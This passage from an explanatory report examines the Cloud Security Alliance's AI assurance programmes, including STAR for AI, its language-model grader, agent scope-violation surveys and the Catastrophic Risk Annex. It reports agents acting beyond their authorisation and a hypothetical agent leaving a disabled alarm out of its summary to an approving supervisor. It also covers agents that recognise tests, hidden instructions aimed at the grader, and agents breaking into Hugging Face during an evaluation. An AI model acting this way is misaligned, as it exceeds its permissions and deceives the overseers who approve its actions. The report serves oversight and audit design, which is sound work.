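The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows a company to answer yes despite minor gaps if it documents them and sets target dates for fixing them. This encourages honesty, since a company that had to answer no might be tempted to leave the gap out. But the company also decides what counts as minor, and a buyer who only counts the yes answers won't see which ones have gaps.

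The temporary safeguard, the list of approved phone numbers, strictly belongs under output validation (AIS-10), a different control, because it restricts what the assistant tells customers. A buyer has to read both answers to understand how well the bank has protected its customers.

CSA gives auditors six checks for AIS-09. The checks cover the bank's written procedures, its technical filters, whether it regularly has people attack the system ("red teaming"), what it did about their findings, how it monitors the filter and how often it reviews the filter. An auditor could do most of these checks thoroughly. They could read the filter's rules, send a payment message with a spelled-out number through the test version, and compare the date of the red team's report with the date of the fix.

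No auditor could verify that a system will resist every hostile message. If the red team tried 200 and none worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5% by the standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by 200), assuming that real attacks resemble the ones in the test. A fraudster can keep trying until one wording works and then send it to every customer. CSA sets no maximum failure rate in its six checks, so the auditor has to judge what rate is acceptable.

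The auditor also has the same problems as the bank, because the supplier reveals little about the model and may replace it after the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance still expects customers to do some checking of their own, and its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* says auditors should confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its provider's audits.

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched STAR for AI on 23 October 2025 as an extension of STAR, its registry and assurance programme for cloud services. To reach Level 1, a company publishes its answers to the AI-CAIQ questionnaire, which nobody outside the company has to check. Publication still has some value because customers can compare suppliers and confront a company whose answers turn out to be false.

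Level 2 opened on 20 November 2025. It required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire with a passing score from Valid-AI-ted, CSA's automated grader. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, explained that ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private firms carry out the audits. The certificate is evidence that a company has such a process, but Bologa pointed out that it doesn't guarantee ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

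The original Level 2 did not require any outsider to check that a company's controls worked. A human auditor examined how the company managed AI, and a language model read its answers about individual controls. CSA called this an initial version and has since partly closed the gap. Its *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) sets rules for certification firms that assess the AICM itself during an ISO audit. CSA's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026), published the same day, gives those firms a scale for scoring how well a company manages its controls.

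CSA has also widened the entrance to Level 2. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* page lists routes based on ISO/IEC 42001, on the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, on both, or on SOC 2, a type of report in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls. All four still require a questionnaire that has passed Valid-AI-ted. Level 2 therefore no longer tells a buyer that a company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the buyer has to look up which route it took:

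| Designation | Who examines the company's answers | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Nobody outside the company | The company has made public claims |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted badge | A language model | The claims are complete and clear |
| Level 2, original version | A language model, while human auditors examine how the company manages AI | The company also has a working process for managing AI |
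| Level 2, ISO routes under the 2026 rules | Human auditors and a language model | An outsider has also assessed the controls |

Human assessment of the controls is an advance, and the AICM requires testing, as the bank's red team shows. But its auditors mostly confirm that a company tests its systems and acts on the results. They don't measure how often a model misbehaves, so two companies with the same designation could have models of very different reliability. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* also found that the AICM did not yet fully cover autonomous behaviour and loss of human oversight, gaps that CSA plans to address in a Catastrophic Risk Annex.

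### Who is on the registry

Microsoft and Zendesk, which makes customer service software, were the first companies to reach Level 2. According to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification*, the security company Andesite became the third in January 2026. In August 2026, Microsoft and Zendesk each had Level 2 and a Level 1 questionnaire with the Valid-AI-ted badge.

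Security Boulevard grouped Anthropic and Sierra, a maker of customer service agents, with Microsoft and Zendesk as companies that had submitted to the registry. Anthropic and Sierra had done so, but they submitted much less than the other two. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) showed only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the start of December 2026, with no questionnaire and no STAR for AI level. Anthropic was a founding partner of the AI Safety Initiative, so its limited submission is a weak endorsement of the programme that grew out of the initiative. Sierra's listing in June 2026 had the same kind of certificate and an out-of-date cloud questionnaire.

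A listing covers one service, not the whole company. Microsoft's Level 2 applies to Microsoft 365, including its Copilot assistant. In August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft Azure* (2016) showed no STAR for AI entry for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and CSA had marked Azure's cloud questionnaire as out of date. CSA marks a cloud self-assessment as "deprecated" after a year without an update. Microsoft 365's and Zendesk's AI questionnaires, both based on the first version of the AICM, dated from 18 November 2025, so by the same standard they were due for renewal in November 2026.

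Security Boulevard was most concerned that companies selling security tools for AI agents were absent from the STAR for AI registry, although their customers would want to hold them to the same standards. A registry is most useful when a buyer can compare all the likely suppliers, and this one is still far from that.

### A language model as examiner

In June 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) launched Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to grade each answer in a cloud self-assessment questionnaire against CSA's guidance and suggest improvements. CSA admitted at the launch that self-assessments "vary widely" in quality and that customers had to interpret them (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). CSA's chief executive, Reavis (2025), argued in *Valid-AI-ted* that a model could apply one standard to more than 4,000 assessments and return comments in minutes, while manual spot checks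 took weeks.

This should make thin answers rarer. A bank that wrote only "we filter inputs" would probably learn that it had to say what it filters and how it tests the filter. But the grader sees only what the bank writes, so two banks that submitted the same description would probably get the same score even if one had never switched its filter on.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) fairly described the AI badge as a sign that answers meet its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". Its June announcement had gone further, presenting the cloud badge as assurance of "a robust security baseline", which nobody can establish from written answers alone. Reavis hoped that the system would eventually read settings and logs directly, which would address this objection much better.

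The terms for the cloud version also made the badge less informative. CSA showed detailed scores only to the company that submitted the answers. Members could resubmit without limit and others up to ten times, so a company that passed on its ninth attempt had the same badge as one that passed on its first. Repeated attempts are useful if the company improves its security in between, but a company could also use a chatbot to improve only its wording. CSA offered the scoring rubric and prompts to software firms with a CCM licence, which would make it easier still to write answers that pass.

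CSA described the grading as objective and accurate, but its launch announcement included no comparison with human auditors. CSA could test the claim by having experienced auditors grade a few hundred answers, including some that are well written but false, and publishing how often the model's grades matched theirs. Applicants, who want to pass, could also try to hide instructions to the model in their answers.

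### The TAISE certificate and CSA's interest in its own framework

CSA also certifies people through the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) certificate, which it developed with Northeastern University. Most of the course's listed developers work at Northeastern. The course has ten self-paced modules. According to CSA's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* page, it covers skills including threat modelling, risk management, compliance, data privacy, AI ethics and the continuous monitoring of AI systems.

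The exam has 60 multiple-choice questions, six for each module, and candidates have two hours. They need 80%, or 48 correct answers, to pass. The Cloud Security Alliance charges $795 for the course and two exam attempts, and sets no prerequisites. Candidates take the exam online, unsupervised, and may use their notes.

The word "Expert" in the certificate's title overstates its level, which its own page lists as "Foundational". An employer can take the certificate as a sign that someone has probably studied the field's vocabulary and main ideas. It is weak evidence of skill, because candidates take the exam unsupervised and could give the questions to a chatbot, and because a multiple-choice exam can't show whether someone could secure a real system. CSA could fix these problems by supervising the exam and adding a practical task.

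CSA writes the AICM, runs the registry, grades the questionnaires and sells training in AI safety. It therefore has a reason to make its framework seem necessary and to keep the badges attainable for paying members. When Valid-AI-ted launched, members used it for free, while others paid $595.

In CSA's defence, anyone can download and use the AICM for free, and outside firms conduct the ISO audits, although they too earn money from certification. Resilient Cyber, which reviewed the first version's spreadsheets, called it "a robust and coherent approach" and particularly liked the comparisons with other frameworks. The review supports the AICM's quality as a catalogue, but it did not examine whether companies that follow it become safer. With only three companies at Level 2 in January 2026, it is too early to compare their incident records with those of other companies.

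Yeoh has no visible role in the AICM or TAISE. CSA's announcements of the AICM quote Reavis, and Bregkou credited version 1.1 to the Security Controls Catalog Working Group and the wider CSA research community. Yeoh is not among the developers or editors on CSA's *TAISE Contributors* list.

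## Extending the controls to AI agents and loss of control

Most controls in the AICM protect an AI system from attackers, or from mistakes by the people who run it. In 2026 CSA turned to containing AI systems that can take actions nobody approved. It set up a charity for its AI work and published surveys and guidance on AI agents, which act through software tools, often over many steps, with limited human direction. It also began writing controls against loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Yeoh co-leads the work on those controls, which is his clearest role in CSA's AI safety programme.

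### The CSAI Foundation

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the CSAI Foundation at the RSA Conference on 23 March 2026 as the next stage of the AI Safety Initiative. Reavis (2026) had explained the reasons three days earlier in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*. He argued that ordinary software carries out instructions, whereas agents start actions themselves, so they need identities, permissions and oversight much as employees do. The "control plane" is the set of systems that would provide these. Reavis thought written guidance was no longer enough and wanted CSA to run some of those systems itself. The foundation's plans therefore include monitoring agents in use and certifying individual agents, as well as people and companies.

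The foundation is a charity under US tax law, whereas CSA is a business league. Charitable status makes it easier for philanthropic funders to pay for the work, although Reavis did not give this as a reason. CSA lists four organisations as funding the foundation's mission. One is the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The other three, Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler, sell security products, so the foundation shares some of CSA's dependence on companies with a commercial interest in its advice.

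Yeoh's stated role is co-leading one of the foundation's projects, the Catastrophic Risk Annex, with Catteddu. His name does not appear in the launch announcement or on the foundation's main page.

### How agents change the security problem

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) calls it a "scope violation" when an agent goes beyond its intended task, authority or access. In one of its examples, a company wants a purchasing agent to suggest suppliers, but the agent emails one of them to ask for a quote. In another, an agent that handles IT support requests changes a cloud system's settings without authorisation while trying to fix a fault. Either can happen without an attacker if the instructions are vague, the agent has more access than it needs, or it chooses an intermediate step that nobody considered.

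Identity is the most familiar part of the problem. Agents add to the machine identities Yeoh discussed in 2024, and they often share accounts or use their creators' access, which makes it hard to tell who did what. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

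Permissions are harder to adapt. Traditional access rules specify which systems an account can reach, but the purchasing agent may have been allowed to send email. CSA therefore recommends checking each action when the agent attempts it. A rule against emailing new suppliers would be easy to enforce this way, but a rule that distinguishes a sensible repair from an overreach when an agent changes settings is much harder to write, because the difference depends on what the requester wanted.

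Agents also act quickly, and one that connects several systems can spread a mistake through all of them before anyone notices. Afterwards, investigators need to know what instruction the agent received, how the agent interpreted it and which steps it took. Ordinary logs often record only the final actions. Investigators can ask the agent for its reasons, but a language model may give a plausible but false explanation.

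The foundation has taken over two specifications that address parts of this. The compliance software company Vanta contributed one for securing agents' actions as they happen, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). The other applies "Zero Trust", the principle of checking every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

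### How often agents exceed their scope

CSA's most quoted evidence on agents comes from an online survey of 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. In CSA's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while CSA's analysts interpreted the answers.

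Neither CSA's announcement nor its summary gives the exact wording of the questions, so an incident "involving" an agent could mean that the agent misbehaved, for example by deleting a database, or that a thief stole the agent's password.

The figures on scope are also less clear than the headline. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations said agents exceeded their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and CSA's announcement adds that 8% said they never did. That leaves 39% unexplained. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, apparently counting everyone who hadn't answered "never". Some of those respondents may have answered "rarely" or "don't know".

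With 445 responses, chance alone could move the 47% by about five points either way. Other errors could be larger. People who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about them, which would raise the figure. But only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, so some respondents probably had incidents they never noticed.

The survey is reasonable evidence that agents overstep in many companies, but it doesn't show that people are losing control of them in the sense that worries AI safety researchers. Detection and response took five hours or longer at 58% of organisations. An agent could do a lot of damage in that time, but staff who find and fix the fault are still in charge of the system.

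In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 38% of respondents require human approval when an agent's action exceeds its scope and 24% require a log entry, but only 11% block the action automatically. Many also overestimate their visibility into agents. Although 68% were highly confident in it, in the past year 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about.

### The "Mythos-ready" guidance

Companies also face attackers who use AI. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos can find previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic at first restricted the model to Project Glasswing, a programme that gave major software suppliers time to find and fix flaws in their own products. CSA responded with guidance on building a "Mythos-ready" security programme.

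In SecurityWeek's *‘Mythos-Ready’ Security*, journalist Kevin Townsend described the model's effect in his own words, writing that finding a flaw and exploiting it had become "effectively simultaneous". Taken literally, the phrase goes too far, because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to build a working attack and reach a vulnerable machine. But defenders also need time to test a fix and install it everywhere, and an attacker only has to finish before they do.

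CSA mostly advised companies to do familiar things thoroughly, such as dividing their networks into segments, restricting outgoing traffic and requiring more than a password at login. It also advised them to rehearse several serious incidents in the same week, automate repairs where they can, and reconsider how much downtime they will accept in order to install fixes sooner. This advice is sound even if Mythos proves less dangerous than Townsend feared. He pointed out that the guidance, oddly, didn't mention backups.

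CSA also urged security teams to use AI agents throughout their work, because people alone can't keep up with automated attacks. This conflicts somewhat with its advice on scope, since an agent that repairs software needs permission to change it and saves the most time when nobody has to approve each change. A company that wants its defences to react faster has to rely more on automatic limits, which few of CSA's respondents had.

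Neither SecurityWeek's article nor CSA's August 2026 announcement of research building on the guidance mentions Yeoh, so neither is evidence that he contributed. The organisers of the 2026 CSO Cybersecurity Awards & Conference did list him as a speaker in a 45-minute session on 12 May about how heads of security should respond to Mythos. They called the model's announcement an "inflection point" and stressed the model's ability to find unknown flaws overnight. There appears to be no public account of what Yeoh said at the session.

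### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

In the annex, CSA tries to extend the AICM and STAR for AI from ordinary security failures to large-scale, irreversible harm. Its scenarios include loss of human oversight and uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems. The CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page names Coefficient Giving as "Founding Benefactor" and describes the research as independent and non-commercial. CSA's announcements don't give the size of the grant. This funding makes the annex less dependent on security vendors than CSA's commissioned surveys are.

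CSA's description of the project has changed. In March 2026 it planned to research "existential threats from highly transformational future AI" and run pilot audits on frontier models, the most capable available. By late April it was concentrating on what auditors could test in systems that organisations already use. That is more practical, but a company's customer service agent may have little in common with the future systems CSA described in March.

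The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) argued that many existing controls are too abstract to check, too static to capture what a system does while running, or too narrow to deal with failures across several systems. It set out four phases:

| Phase | Dates | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Write the controls | June to September 2026 | Set limits on autonomy, use of tools and containment; list high-risk scenarios; decide what evidence auditors need |
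| Make them testable | October to December 2026 | Design tests of whether a model resists attempts to make it break its rules, and whether tool restrictions and containment work |
| Try them out | January to June 2027 | Run pilot assessments with AI labs, other companies and cloud providers; train assessors |
| Expand the programme | July to December 2027 | Publish registry entries and a report on the state of catastrophic risk controls |

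In August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the project again, this time with three phases, ending with the pilot audits. It wrote that an expert group in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security "will convene", although the project page describes the group as already at work. The discrepancy may just be loose wording.

The first phase should have ended in September, but CSA does not appear to have published any of the controls. CSA's *Announcements* from 21 October to 12 November 2026 include two reports that were in public review in August, but nothing from the annex. The expert group may have drafts, but for now outsiders can judge only the plan and the reasoning behind it.

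### Does the annex's argument work?

CSA hasn't set out that reasoning formally, but the plan assumes that a catastrophic risk can be written as a set of controls, that auditors can test those controls in production, and that controls that pass the tests make a catastrophe less likely.

The claim about writing controls is most convincing when the danger comes from one identifiable mechanism. CSA's examples of things to test include kill switches, which shut a system down. An invented control for one might look like this:

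| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Control | The operator can stop an agent, and any other agents it has started, within one minute |
| Evidence | Records of the last two drills |
| Test | An auditor orders a stop without warning, then looks for anything still running |
| Failure | Any activity continues after a minute, or the stop works only if the agent cooperates |

This is much more specific than a promise to maintain human oversight, and two auditors who ran the test would probably agree on the result.

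Other dangers come from the way several parts interact. Engineers in aviation and other industries study these with methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed. In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas begin with the losses people want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system and what information they receive. Next they ask when an instruction could be dangerous, for instance because it comes too late or not at all. Finally, they work out how that could happen.

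Suppose a company requires a supervisor to approve every change that the IT support agent makes. The agent writes a short summary of each change, and the supervisor approves 200 changes a day. One summary leaves out that the change will also switch off an alarm, and the supervisor approves the change. An auditor who checked whether the agent could bypass approval would have passed this system, because the agent never did. An analyst using STPA would examine what the supervisor could see and how much time they had.

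CSA could use STPA to decide which controls to write, but STPA doesn't replace controls. It produces no pass mark, its results depend on the analysts' skill, and it is hard to compare across companies. It would fit naturally into the annex's planned list of high-risk scenarios if the expert group works backwards from possible losses instead of starting with the AICM's existing controls.

Testing in production works well for the kill switch, since a drill causes only a short interruption. It works less well for some of CSA's other examples. A test of whether an agent can get around human approval covers only the attempts made, as with the red team's test of the bank's filter. CSA also wants to validate the detection of "emergent behavior", which roughly means behaviour that nobody designed or predicted. Auditors can stage unusual behaviour to see whether it triggers an alarm, but only behaviour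 they have thought of.

Auditors cannot responsibly recreate a catastrophe in a working hospital or power grid. They would have to use a milder scenario or a copy of the system, which the agent might recognise as a test. That could seriously distort a test of whether the agent would try to gain more access, but it would matter little when testing a switch that cuts the agent's access whatever it does.

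The claim that tested controls make a catastrophe less likely has the least support, because no company has a record of catastrophes to compare before and after an audit. CSA could instead measure warning signs, such as how often agents exceed their scope, how long staff take to notice, and how often a stop command fails. So few companies automatically block out-of-scope actions that the annex could well reduce ordinary incidents. Its effect on the risk of a catastrophe depends on whether catastrophes and ordinary incidents have similar causes.

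The usefulness of STAR for AI also depends on which companies take part. It is voluntary, and companies with careful procedures have the most to gain from an audit, so the registry could fill up with good results while the most dangerous systems stay outside it.

### A hard case: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The annex project had begun only in June, so the incident isn't evidence that the annex failed. In some ways it supports CSA's plan, which includes writing controls for containing agents and limiting their use of tools. A good test of whether the agents could reach outside systems might have revealed the problem beforehand. The incident also supports CSA's complaint that existing controls are too narrow, since checking one agent at a time can miss what several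 do together.

But the break-in began in an evaluation, where an auditor who examined only production systems would not have looked. The annex also relies on tests, and testing what an agent can do may itself cause harm if the agent reaches systems outside the test environment. An auditor would need to check that the test environment is contained too.

The annex could cover a case like this only if AI labs let auditors examine their internal evaluations, and perhaps their training runs, as well as the products they sell. CSA plans pilot assessments with labs from January 2027, but it hasn't named any participating labs in its announcements.
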